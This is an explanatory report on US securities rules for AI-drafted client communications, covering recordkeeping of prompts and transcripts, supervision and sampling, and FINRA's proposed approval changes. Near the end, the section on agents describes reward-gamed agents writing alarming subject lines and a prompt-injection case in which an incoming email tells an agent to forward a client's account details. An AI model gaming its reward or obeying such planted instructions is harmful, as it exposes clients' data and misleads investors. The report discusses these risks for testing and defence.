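The final text of a communication becomes a record when someone sends it. A draft that the broker emails to a colleague for comments also becomes a record at that point, because it is an inter-office communication even if no client ever receives it. Sending the final text doesn't turn earlier, unsent versions into records, because the rule requires a copy of what the firm sent and does not mention earlier versions.

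The rule of thumb also depends on the earlier question of whether an output counts as a communication. If it is a communication that the firm *received* from the model, it became a record when it appeared on the broker's screen, whether or not the broker used it. A firm can safely delete unused outputs only if they are not communications.

Rule 204-2(a)(11) requires an adviser to keep each advertisement that it "disseminates", so the rule does not cover versions of a web page that the marketing department rejected, unless the adviser tested them on real visitors.

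Prompts can also become records for reasons that have nothing to do with communications:

- An adviser that advertises a rate of return must keep the working papers behind the figure, under Rule 204-2(a)(16). If a model calculated the return, the prompt, the data and the output are probably among those papers.
- The firm must keep approvals. If a principal approved a mass mailing on the strength of its prompt and a few samples, the approval would be meaningless without them.
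- A customer who types a question into the firm's chatbot has written a prompt, but she has also sent the firm a communication, and the answer is a communication back to her. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats chatbot outputs as within the retention rules, depending on their audience. Only the hidden instructions and documents that the firm's software adds to her question are open to dispute.

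### FINRA's sentence about prompt logs

FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 presents keeping prompts as an option, though many commentators have concluded from one sentence in it that FINRA now requires brokers to keep them. The report lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs to confirm that a tool performs as expected and behaves compliantly. That monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". FINRA adds in the same item that a firm may track which model version it used and when, and have people check outputs for errors and bias.

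The wording makes the suggestion optional in two ways, and its purpose is to find out whether the tool works. A firm could follow it by keeping logs for only 90 days or keeping only a sample, and neither would satisfy Rule 17a-4. The same report (FINRA, 2025) also covers books and records in a separate chapter from generative AI. Archive Intel, a company that sells message archiving, argues that the sentence is about how a firm governs its own AI systems and does not extend the recordkeeping rules. The company would make more money if firms believed the opposite, so its reading deserves some extra weight.

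The sentence still matters to a firm that FINRA examines. The law firm Debevoise points out in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that FINRA was much more specific about monitoring than a year earlier. If an examiner asks how a firm knows that its drafting assistant isn't inventing fund fees, a firm with no logs may have little evidence to show. Keeping logs also creates a risk, since an examiner or an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for prompts that the firm had no duty to keep.

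In Almazora's account of the 2027 report, FINRA warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of AI agents, which is presumably why it suggests activity logs. Almazora mentions no duty to keep prompts. An agent's activity log could show which accounts it opened and which messages it sent without preserving every instruction. The 2027 report therefore seems to go further on agents but leave the treatment of ordinary drafting prompts unchanged. A news article is weak evidence for this, however, because the answer could depend on the report's exact wording.

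### Meeting transcripts and summaries

The SEC wrote its communications rules for written messages, so a broker who recommends a fund on a video call does not create a record under Rule 17a-4(b)(4) just by talking. If the broker turns on an AI assistant, it produces a full transcript and a one-page summary of the call, which the firm then has to classify.

Under the current wording, the best guide is what happens to the text next. Many meeting tools email the summary to everyone who attended. If the client attended, the firm has sent the client a written communication about a recommendation and must keep a copy. If only staff attended, the summary looks like an inter-office communication. A transcript that sits unopened in a storage folder is harder to classify because nobody has sent it. Under the broker's rule, it is probably not a communication until someone passes it on, but a firm that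 uses the transcript as its note of the advice should expect an examiner to treat it as a firm record.

SIFMA wants the SEC's recordkeeping rules to exclude AI-generated summaries, transcripts and recordings from platforms such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams. Its October 2025 letter lists them among materials that "are not communications at all". SIFMA has a fair argument. Turning on an AI assistant leaves a firm with thousands of documents to keep that it would not otherwise have, so the current rule favors firms with worse notes.

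But SIFMA's proposed text covers more than unsent transcripts. It would remove digitally created summaries of oral communications from the definition of a communication, with no exception for a summary that the firm emails to a customer. A broker could then recommend a fund by video, let the assistant email the customer a summary of the reasons, and argue that nobody needs to keep it. The SEC could fix this by adding a few words that limit the exclusion to text that stays inside the tool.

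Errors make summaries a bigger problem than transcripts. A model might write that a client agreed to take more risk when she had only asked what more risk would mean. If the summary is a record, the firm has to keep the faulty version, and it would be sensible to keep a dated correction as well. If nobody noticed the error, the firm's archive would contain false evidence against the client in any later dispute.

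A clinician who uses an AI scribe reviews and signs its note, and the signed note is the medical record. Hospitals and vendors differ on whether they keep the audio and transcript behind it. In states where clients are entitled to their lawyer's entire file, an AI transcript of a client meeting would probably be part of that file. European investment firms already have to record calls about client orders, so a transcript of those calls adds little to what they must keep.

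### The dispute over narrowing the duty

Securities firms probably worry more about prompts because the SEC spent several years punishing them for lost text messages. These "off-channel" communications are business messages that staff send through personal phones or apps that the firm doesn't archive. SIFMA counts more than 90 SEC cases and over $2.2 billion in penalties, while Sidley puts penalties from the SEC and FINRA since 2022 at over $1.1 billion. Sidley's figure matches what the SEC announced for a single group of 16 firms in September 2022, so SIFMA's is more likely to reflect the total.

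SIFMA mainly objects that the SEC applied something close to strict liability, holding a firm at fault for a missing message however hard it had tried to prevent the loss. The present Commission largely agrees with the critics. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade body for investment funds, quotes the Commission in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) as saying that the cases "identified no direct investor harm from those violations".

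These cases explain why firms keep documents that no rule clearly requires. Competitors have paid nine-figure sums for missing texts, so firms have little reason to risk a similar penalty to save the cost of storing prompts. In SIFMA's 2026 survey, 44% of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had determined they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents.

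Off-channel messages and unsaved prompts leave different gaps in a firm's records. When a broker texts a client from a personal phone, the firm has no copy of what the client read. If the broker instead drafts an email with a public chatbot and sends it from a work account, the firm has the full final text and so a complete record of the communication. It has still lost control of any client information the broker typed into the chatbot, which is a serious privacy problem.

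#### What the industry wants

In an October 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the SEC to limit retention to business communications with clients about securities, plus some internal ones, and to drop the "business as such" test. It proposed a three-year retention period for both brokers and advisers. Under its proposed safe harbor, a firm with reasonable procedures would not break the rule merely because some messages went missing. SIFMA also asked the SEC to exclude AI tools' inputs and outputs.

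Under a literal reading of the last request, Rule 17a-4(b)(4) would no longer require brokers to keep their chatbots' conversations with customers, an effect SIFMA doesn't discuss. No employee checks these AI-drafted messages before the customer reads them. SIFMA's proposed text for brokers has no separate exclusion for AI, but it covers only messages between a person who must register with the broker-dealer and a natural person who is a customer, and a chatbot is not a registered person. FINRA's own rules would still cover some of the conversations. An amendment that excluded only the prompts and outputs that staff use internally would avoid the problem.

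In May 2026, the Investment Company Institute (ICI) and the Investment Adviser Association (IAA) sent the SEC a joint letter about the recordkeeping rule for advisers, asking for a safe harbor and an end to strict liability. They also argue that a large archive of client messages is a target for hackers, so a rule that makes firms store more can end up harming the investors it is meant to protect. This argument has some force for prompts, because staff often paste whole account histories into them. The IAA suggests that the SEC consider issuing guidance on new technologies in the meantime, which might be a faster way than a new rule to settle whether firms must keep prompts.

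The evidence on how much money and time firms spend on retention comes mostly from SIFMA's survey, which SIFMA describes as small and informal. Broker-dealers reported spending between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage, and from 2,000 hours a year on retention at smaller firms to 42,320 at one large firm. One respondent reported that senior leaders sometimes spend 10–15% of their time on questions about generative AI. These answers come from firms with an interest in looser rules. SIFMA's estimate of more than 1 trillion communications a year also needs checking, because 28 million each weekday over 250 working days is 7 billion.

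The SEC (2025) estimated in a paperwork notice that a broker-dealer spends an average of 254 hours a year preserving everything that Rule 17a-4 covers, or roughly 840,000 hours across about 3,298 active broker-dealers. The average includes many very small firms, so it doesn't refute SIFMA's figures, but it suggests that the heaviest burdens fall on a minority of large firms.

#### Why the duty is broad

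Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), another law firm's analysis, gives two reasons why some at the SEC may resist SIFMA's request. The agency finished formally updating Rule 17a-4 only in October 2022, and it has consistently said that its examiners and enforcement lawyers depend on firms' records.

Another reason to require firms to keep messages broadly is that an investigator can't tell beforehand which ones will matter, and a firm that decides for itself which are "substantive" has an interest in the answer. The proposal in SIFMA's 2026 letter would exclude internal messages between a registered person and just one other person, including those in which a broker might tell a colleague to keep quiet about a fee.

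The prompt about Mrs Ortiz is the same kind of evidence. The email to her might mention the withdrawal fee in a subordinate clause near the end, and a reviewer who saw only the email could blame clumsy writing. The prompt shows that the broker did it on purpose. FINRA can find an email misleading without proving intent, but intent matters a good deal to whether the case is treated as carelessness or fraud, and to the size of the penalty.

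This is the best argument for keeping prompts, and it is strongest for instructions about a particular client or product, which are the ones likely to reveal a motive. A rule covering only those prompts would provide most of the benefit while requiring firms to keep far fewer of them, but firms would need a reliable way to identify them. Nobody has yet shown regulators how often prompts contain evidence that the final text lacks, so it is hard to say whether the benefit would justify even this narrower duty.

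SIFMA wants to exclude automated and bot-generated messages, along with administrative emails such as password resets, from the internal communications that a broker keeps. FINRA has also raised a question about automatically generated account messages. An exemption is easy to defend when software fills in a fixed template to tell a client that a statement is ready. But a language model notifying a client of a high cash balance might add a sentence suggesting a fund that pays more, which is a recommendation. An exemption would have to depend on what the message contains rather than on whether software sent it.

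#### The SEC's two rulemakings

The agenda the SEC published in July 2026 includes both of its recordkeeping rules. One item would amend Rule 204-2 for advisers. The other would clarify, or perhaps remove, the phrase "business as such" in Rule 17a-4, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Sidley reports that the SEC labels both items deregulatory, which suggests that it means to narrow the duties, but the labels don't show whether it will address prompts, outputs or transcripts.

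In its summary *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026), the law firm Proskauer gives October 2026 as the expected date for both proposals but warns that most practitioners don't regard such dates as meaningful. The SEC itself describes the precise dates as uncertain in its *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026).

Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026. The SEC has been working through other items with the same target date. It had issued its proposal on the custody of client assets by 2 October (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). A proposal on executive pay followed in November, which Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* treats as overdue. The recordkeeping proposals may also be late.

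Even a proposal published this month would need public comment and a final vote, so the current wording will probably govern well into 2027. If the SEC did change its rules, brokers would still have to follow FINRA Rule 2210(b)(4), which uses the retention period and storage format in the SEC's Rule 17a-4 but has its own requirements for which communications with the public a firm must keep and what details must go with them.

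## What it means to supervise a model that drafts

A firm's archive helps a regulator establish what clients received, usually after something has gone wrong. Supervision is meant to prevent such problems, and it requires the firm to run a system of checks for as long as it is in business. Approval is a qualified person's decision, after reading a single text, about whether the firm can use it. Even after a principal approves a fund's web page, the firm still needs some way to notice if the fund later raises its withdrawal fee.

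A firm without working procedures can fail at supervision even if, by luck, it never sends a misleading message, and a firm with a sound system can still send one. This distinction is easy to miss when a language model drafts the messages. A principal's signature on the prompt for 10,000 emails looks like approval of the emails, but it is only one control in a supervisory system, and the firm needs others.

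### What the rules require

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker-dealer to supervise its associated persons (broadly, the people who work in its securities business) through a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. FINRA's predecessor said in 1999 that no system can guarantee compliance, but that a firm's system must be a product of sound thinking about its particular business. A firm can decide how many emails to review based on risk. Under FINRA's guidance, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it, so a supervisor who only clicks through a queue of model drafts has not reviewed them, even if the log marks them as reviewed.

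A companion rule, 3120, requires the firm to test its procedures at least once a year. That interval suits a business whose staff and products change slowly, but a vendor may replace the model inside a drafting assistant several times a year. A firm that tested only annually could then spend most of the year relying on results for a model it no longer used.

SEC Rule 206(4)-7 requires investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, review them at least annually, and appoint a chief compliance officer. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said that inadequate policies are a violation even if nothing else goes wrong. Because the SEC chose not to make advisers approve each advertisement, this compliance program is the main check on what they publish. If an adviser's staff now draft client letters with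 a model, policies that haven't been updated since 2019 are probably already inadequate.

Many firms may be in that position. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported in August that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. Yet a month earlier, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) had reported that 85% of firms in an industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points in a year.

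For lawyers, the American Bar Association's Model Rules divide the duty to supervise according to who does the work. Rule 5.1 requires partners and managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to adopt measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make similar efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 imposes matching duties for nonlawyers whom the firm employs or retains, including outside service companies. Under both rules, a partner or supervisor who learns of a breach in time to limit the damage but does nothing is responsible for it.

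ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies both rules to generative AI. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on permitted uses. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff comply and are trained in the tools' uses and limits. The firm that published an invented success rate would have trouble defending itself under the opinion if it had no policy covering AI in its marketing. A partner who heard that the figure was false and left the page up would be personally responsible.

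Under the opinion, how much checking is enough also depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses a model to summarize a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the model's summaries of a smaller batch against the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all the rest. Here a professional body accepts testing a model as a partial substitute for reading what it produces. But the summaries are for the lawyer's own use, and the lawyer still decides what to tell the client, so the example gives much less support to a firm that wants to send letters nobody has read.

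Medicine has no single counterpart to these rules. A hospital that takes part in Medicare must run a hospital-wide quality program based on data, and its governing body is responsible for the services of contractors as well as its own staff. These requirements don't mention language models, but a hospital that gives its doctors a tool for drafting replies to patients would be wise to include the tool in that program. For instance, it could track how often doctors send drafts unchanged and have a clinician read some of those replies. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 that recommends policies, monitoring and training for AI tools.

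A small medical practice has no equivalent duty to run a quality program, so more depends on the individual doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give with it. Federal privacy rules require the practice to train its staff and sign a contract with any vendor that handles patient information, but these requirements protect confidentiality and do little to ensure accuracy.

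### Employee, vendor or software

Rule 3110 is about supervising people, and a model cannot register with FINRA, sit an exam or lose a license. A firm therefore has to supervise the model through the people who choose, set up and use it. What those people should do depends partly on what they think the model is.

Many lawyers think of a drafting model as a junior employee, and The Florida Bar relies on its guidance about nonlawyer staff for the same reason. The comparison suggests giving the model limited authority, checking its early work closely and relaxing the checks as its record improves. Relaxing them is doubtful, because a model's record applies only to one version used with one kind of prompt. A person who has written 200 good letters will probably write another, but after an update the firm is relying on the record of a different model. Mistakes also spread further, since a model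 can misstate a fee to everyone the firm writes to, not just to one careless broker's clients.

If the model is more like a vendor's service, the firm's main tasks are to investigate the vendor, negotiate the contract and keep checking the work. FINRA holds firms responsible for functions they outsource, and the comments to Model Rule 5.3 take a similar position on law firms. The vendor comparison is useful for choosing contract terms, such as notice before the vendor changes the model or the right to stay on the old version for some weeks. It is less useful for controlling quality, because a model vendor's staff ordinarily read none of the drafts, whereas an advertising agency's staff read the copy before they deliver it.

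Treating a drafting model like other software encourages testing before release and after each change, but it can also create false expectations. A fee calculator gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check whether that answer is right. A drafting model may write a different email on the next run, so passing a test once proves little, and no one can fully specify what counts as "fair and balanced".

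A firm can use more than one of these comparisons. The firm itself owes the duty in every case, so no comparison lowers the standard. Each brings different checks to mind, and a firm that thinks only of its contract with the vendor is likely to forget to test the model.

### Supervising the model instead of the message

When a broker writes an email, reading it is a sensible check, partly because the supervisor also learns something about the broker. When a model writes 10,000 emails, reading one of them shows little about the other 9,999, and reading them all takes longer than most firms would accept. The emails do have a common source, namely the model together with its prompt and the documents it works from. One response to the problem is therefore to supervise that source, with methods that banks developed for the statistical models they use in lending:

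- **Validation before use.** The firm runs the system on test cases built from the content standards in Rule 2210. It counts how often the drafts promise returns, present performance misleadingly or leave out a risk.
- **Monitoring.** The firm applies the same tests to live output, because updates and new prompts change what the model produces. It sets a failure rate at which someone must step in.
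- **Human review by risk.** A person reads every performance claim and anything about complex or leveraged products. For the rest, people read samples.
- **Independent challenge.** Staff who don't answer to the sales desk assess the system and document its known failures, so that an examiner can inspect the controls as well as a handful of emails.

This fits Rule 3110 well, since "reasonably designed" describes a system, not a text. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA similarly asks firms to consider a formal process for reviewing and approving each use of generative AI, involving both business and technology staff. It also recommends robust testing for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, alongside the monitoring and version tracking already described. The law firm Debevoise advises testing before deployment and again whenever the model or its use changes, which is the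 practical reason to log versions.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, goes further, reading the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or quality testing before a firm can demonstrate that its written procedures are reasonably designed. FINRA's wording is softer, because the whole list is optional. Still, a firm with neither oversight nor testing would have trouble explaining how it supervises the model.

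#### The banking guidance

Supporters of this approach often add that bank examiners already know and accept it. The current guidance is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation, generally before a model's first use, and continued monitoring. It also describes "effective challenge", in which experts criticize the model throughout its life and have enough skill, independence and standing to force changes.

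But a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing fast. The guidance's definition of a model would fit them poorly anyway, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The agencies also say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A broker-dealer can use its method, but can't cite the guidance as proof that examiners accept the method for a model that writes emails.

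The exclusion doesn't free banks from governing such models. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on tools that the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeated the exclusion in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI.

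Part of the method is also hard to apply to drafted emails. Banks validate a lending model partly by comparing its predictions with what happened, and within a few years they know which borrowers defaulted. No comparable event reveals whether an email was misleading. That takes judgment, and two principals may disagree, so the firm's failure rate is only as reliable as the people or programs that marked the emails.

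In November 2026 the OCC published a framework that covers generative AI. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term federal agencies use for AI. It advises examiners that controls could be tighter where failure would have worse consequences, rather than where the technology is more sophisticated. On this view, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal text. The OCC used AI to help draft the framework and reports that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

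The OCC's framework separates two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it, and "human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and can intervene in practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice may depend on factors including consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. The framework doesn't bind brokers and creates no new requirements for banks, but these factors are useful. Irreversibility favors prior approval, because a firm can't take back an email that a client has read, while high volume, such as ten thousand emails at once, favors monitoring. Both factors apply to a mass mailing, and the usual compromise is to review a sample.

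### Sampling 10,000 emails

Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 emails about a fund are faulty, say because they leave out the withdrawal fee. A supervisor picks 300 at random and reads them. Each email has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one faulty email is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At two minutes an email, reviewing 300 emails takes ten hours, while reading all 10,000 would take about 333. Reviewing the smaller set is a very efficient way to find out whether the system has a problem.

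Reviewing a sample protects clients poorly if the emails have already gone out. On average, the sample contains three of the 100 faulty emails, but all 100 clients have received theirs. The firm can then search for the rest and send corrections, but some clients may have bought the fund in the meantime.

The same sample would do far more good if someone read it before the firm sent any of the 10,000 emails. If the reviewer found a fault, the firm could fix the prompt and regenerate the emails before anyone outside saw it. A firm can't hold back a chatbot's answers this way, because the client is waiting for them.

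Sampling is also weak against rare faults:

| Faulty emails among 10,000 | Average number in a sample of 300 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |

If ten emails in a mailing of 10,000 are faulty, a supervisor would have to read nearly 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 doesn't show that the mailing has none, because this would happen about one time in twenty even if 100 emails were faulty. These figures assume that the supervisor recognizes every fault. With 100 faulty emails and a sample of 300, a supervisor who recognizes only half the faults has a 78% chance of finding a problem, not 95%.

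Random sampling gives every email the same chance of being read, but a firm often knows which emails are more likely to be faulty. Suppose that 500 of the clients hold an older version of the fund with different fees, and that all 100 faulty emails went to them. If the supervisor suspects that group and reads just 15 of its emails, the chance of finding a fault is about 97%, slightly better than reading 300 from the whole mailing. This is the best argument for review by risk. Because that method depends on someone guessing correctly where the risk lies, a sensible firm would also read a smaller random sample to catch faults nobody anticipated.

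### Why a tested model can still mislead a client

A firm's tests check the text of a communication, but whether it misleads depends partly on who reads it. FINRA requires firms to consider the nature of the audience. For example, an email might describe a fund accurately, state the withdrawal fee and pass every test the firm has, but go to a client who told her broker last week that she will need the money for a house in March. The fee is the most important fact for her, and the email mentions it once, in the fourth paragraph. A model that had her file might have moved the fee up, or might have written something reassuring about long-term growth.

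The firm could add invented clients to its tests, including one who needs her money soon. That would help, but the tests would still cover only the situations its staff thought of.

A related weakness is that a firm will probably validate its drafting assistant with neutral prompts, such as "write to this client about the income fund". The broker who told the model not to dwell on the fee in the email to Mrs Ortiz could have been using the same validated model. It hadn't malfunctioned, and it may have followed the instruction exactly. Supervising the model therefore can't replace supervising the people who use it.

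Another objection is that the firm would knowingly send faulty emails. If validation shows a fault rate of 1% and the firm goes ahead with the mailing, it knows that roughly 100 clients will receive one. The content standards apply to each of those emails, so testing doesn't make them compliant. Supporters can fairly reply that human brokers also leave things out and that 1% might be an improvement. But few firms have measured how often their own staff's emails are faulty, so most can't show it. A known error rate that the firm could reduce by paying for more review may also be less excusable than an unknown one.

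Independent challenge is hard for small firms. Many of the roughly 3,200 brokerage firms that FINRA oversees are too small to employ an expert who understands language models and doesn't report to the person selling the funds. They could buy the assessment from a consultant, limit the model to low-risk work, or keep reading every email. For a firm that sends 30 emails a day, reading them all is cheaper than validating the model.

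Testing the model finds patterns across thousands of emails that reading them individually misses, but catching an email that is wrong for one client, such as someone buying a house, requires reading it. A reasonably designed system for a large mailing probably needs both, with most of the reading reserved for clients whose circumstances make a standard text risky.

### Agents

When an AI agent both writes and sends messages, no one has a chance to review the drafts unless the firm adds a review step. In its 2025 report, FINRA suggests that firms decide where an agent needs human oversight, how to track its actions and how to restrict what it can do. It also warns that an agent with a badly designed reward, the measure of success used to train it, could pursue results that harm investors. For example, an agent rewarded for client replies might learn to write alarming subject lines.

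FINRA's December 2026 report contains firmer suggestions. According to Almazora, FINRA suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether, in addition to the narrow access, activity logs and shutdown authority already described. A similar limit for communications would let the agent save a draft but not send it. Almazora's account doesn't mention email among the systems to close off, so firms have to decide for themselves whether to restrict it.

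A firm also has to include hostile messages when it tests agents that read incoming mail. A message from outside may contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a request to forward a client's account details, and the agent may follow them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) quotes the president of the security company CrowdStrike predicting that prompts will be "the new malware". Validation against Rule 2210's content standards wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the test cases would be ordinary requests.

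### Models that supervise

Firms have long used software to search staff emails for words such as "guaranteed". A language model can also flag "you really can't lose on this one", which contains no forbidden word. FINRA's advice on such tools adds little to the policies on reliability and accuracy already mentioned.

Invented but plausible figures show the appeal of a reviewing model. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty emails and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In the mailing with 100 faulty emails, it flags 90 of them along with 495 sound ones. A person can read those 585 emails in under 20 hours, and ten faulty emails go out instead of 100.

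That calculation assumes that the reviewing model's mistakes are independent of the drafting model's. If both rely on the same outdated fee table, the reviewer will pass every email that repeats the old fee. Using one model for both jobs makes such shared mistakes more likely. Rule 3110 generally forbids supervisors to supervise their own activities. The ban concerns people, but the reason for it applies here too.

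The SEC has so far said little about these questions. When it announced its fiscal 2027 examination priorities, the SEC (2026) listed super intelligence among the technologies that may affect compliance and investor protection and said that it expects "strong, risk-based compliance programs tailored to their businesses", but the announcement sets no standard for testing models or tracking versions. *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) relays Morrison Foerster's observation that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks. Examiners are therefore more likely to raise an adviser's drafting model in a general review of the compliance program than as a separate topic.

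The SEC has been clearer about its own staff's use of AI. Its examiners plan to use it, and Hunter reports that the tools should supplement their judgment, not replace it. That instruction doesn't bind firms, but a firm that let a model clear emails with no person involved would be relying on AI more than SEC examiners are allowed to.

A firm can test how far to trust a reviewing model by planting emails with known faults in the queue and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, its catch rate for faults of that kind is roughly 90%. That estimate no longer holds once the vendor updates the drafting or reviewing model, so the firm has to repeat the test with a new batch after each update.

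## Approval before use in securities marketing

A broker-dealer generally cannot send a promotional text to a hundred retail investors until a principal has approved it, no matter how well the firm has tested the model that drafted it. In July 2026, FINRA proposed to drop this requirement and let each firm decide which texts a principal must approve before use. One reason it gave was the speed and volume of AI-generated text.

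### What a principal must approve today

Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The principal's registration must cover the product. For example, a principal who holds only a Series 26 registration, which covers mutual funds and variable contracts, cannot approve an advertisement for a business development company (a vehicle that invests mostly in smaller businesses). For research reports, a specially registered supervisory analyst can approve the text instead.

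FINRA exempts some retail communications from prior approval, as long as the firm supervises them in the way it supervises correspondence:

- Posts on an "online interactive electronic forum", such as status updates on social media. An older version of the rule treated these posts as public appearances, like a broker's answers at a seminar.
- Texts that make no recommendation and promote none of the firm's products or services, such as a note on the day's markets or an explanation of how a retirement account works.
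- Certain commentaries that fall outside FINRA's definition of a research report, unless they make a recommendation.

A firm can also skip approval when it reuses a text that another firm has filed, if FINRA found in its review letter that the text appeared consistent with its standards and the reusing firm has not materially altered it. A broker who asks a model to rewrite a fund company's brochure in a friendlier tone may lose this exemption, and a principal would then have to approve the new version.

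The exemption for non-promotional texts is just as easy to lose. FINRA gives the example of a notice that tells members of a retirement plan which funds will replace the old ones. No principal has to approve this notice, but it loses its exemption if the firm adds a headline promoting the new funds. A model asked to make the notice more engaging might well add such a headline. So a firm that relies on this exemption for thousands of AI-drafted notices still needs a person or a program to check each one for promotion, which uses up some of the time the exemption saves.

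The forum exemption covers interactive content but not static content, which stays up longer. FINRA now concedes that the two have become harder to tell apart. Only the author can change a social media post, which makes it look static, but other users can comment on it and share it within seconds.

### What the firm must file

Filing lets FINRA's staff check a text after the firm's own principal has approved it. The timing of the filing depends on the product and on how long the firm has been a FINRA member.

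| Retail communications the firm must file | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anything that a firm in its first year of membership publishes in public media, such as an open website | At least 10 business days before first use |
| Fund advertisements with performance rankings or comparisons that the fund company or an affiliate devised | At least 10 business days before first use |
| Texts about security futures (futures contracts on single stocks or narrow indexes) | At least 10 business days before first use |
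| Other promotions of a specific registered fund, including exchange-traded funds and variable insurance products | Within 10 business days after first use |
| Texts about certain complex products, such as registered structured notes and public direct participation programs | Within 10 business days after first use |

FINRA can also order a firm that has departed from its standards to file some or all of its communications before using them. Most forum posts and non-promotional texts need no filing.

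FINRA reports that in 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review communications filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. If a firm files on the last permitted day, about five weeks can pass between a client first reading a faulty fund email and the firm hearing from FINRA. Until then, the principal's approval is the only check by a qualified person that the rule guarantees.

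### Advisers and the United Kingdom

Investment advisers have no equivalent of the principal's approval, because the SEC dropped that requirement from its Marketing Rule. This is awkward for a company registered as both a broker-dealer and an adviser. If its model drafts two letters to the same 100 clients, a principal must approve the one promoting a mutual fund that the company sells as a broker, but no rule requires anyone to approve the one promoting its portfolio management service. The online broker Robinhood asked FINRA to align Rule 2210 with the SEC's rule, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025).

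Under section 21 of the United Kingdom's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business must not communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless it is an authorized firm or an authorized firm has approved the content. Some communications are exempt, but a breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Since February 2024, an authorized firm has generally needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to approve promotions for unauthorized businesses.

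An authorized UK firm can issue its own promotions without anyone else's approval. It must make sure they are fair, clear and not misleading, but the FCA has no general rule that a named, specially registered person must sign each one. So a UK broker has more freedom than a US broker in how it checks AI-drafted emails to clients about a fund.

An unauthorized start-up that wants its model to write investment advertisements has much less freedom. It must find an authorized firm to check that the advertisements comply with the FCA's rules and approve them. The FCA also forbids firms to approve promotions made in a personal visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". If a chatbot's conversation counts as interactive dialogue, no firm could approve the chatbot's promotions, and the start-up would need an exemption or its own authorization.

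### What Regulatory Notice 26-14 would change

On 9 July 2026, FINRA published proposed amendments to Rule 2210. According to freewritings.law's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026), the proposal is one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize how brokers review and supervise communications.

The draft rule text in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2026) would replace the approval requirement with a standard copied almost word for word from the existing rule on institutional communications. Each firm would write procedures for a qualified principal to review retail communications. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size, structure and customers, and be reasonably designed to ensure that the communications comply. A firm could decide that some categories do not need a principal's review before use.

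A firm that made that choice would have to train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure staff follow the procedures. Every firm would have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and show it to FINRA on request.

In writing the procedures, a firm should consider eight factors:

1. How complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it.
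2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text, including people the firm paid or who endorsed the content.
3. Whether the text makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes the firm's products or services.
4. Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party.
5. Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
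7. The medium and the method of distribution.
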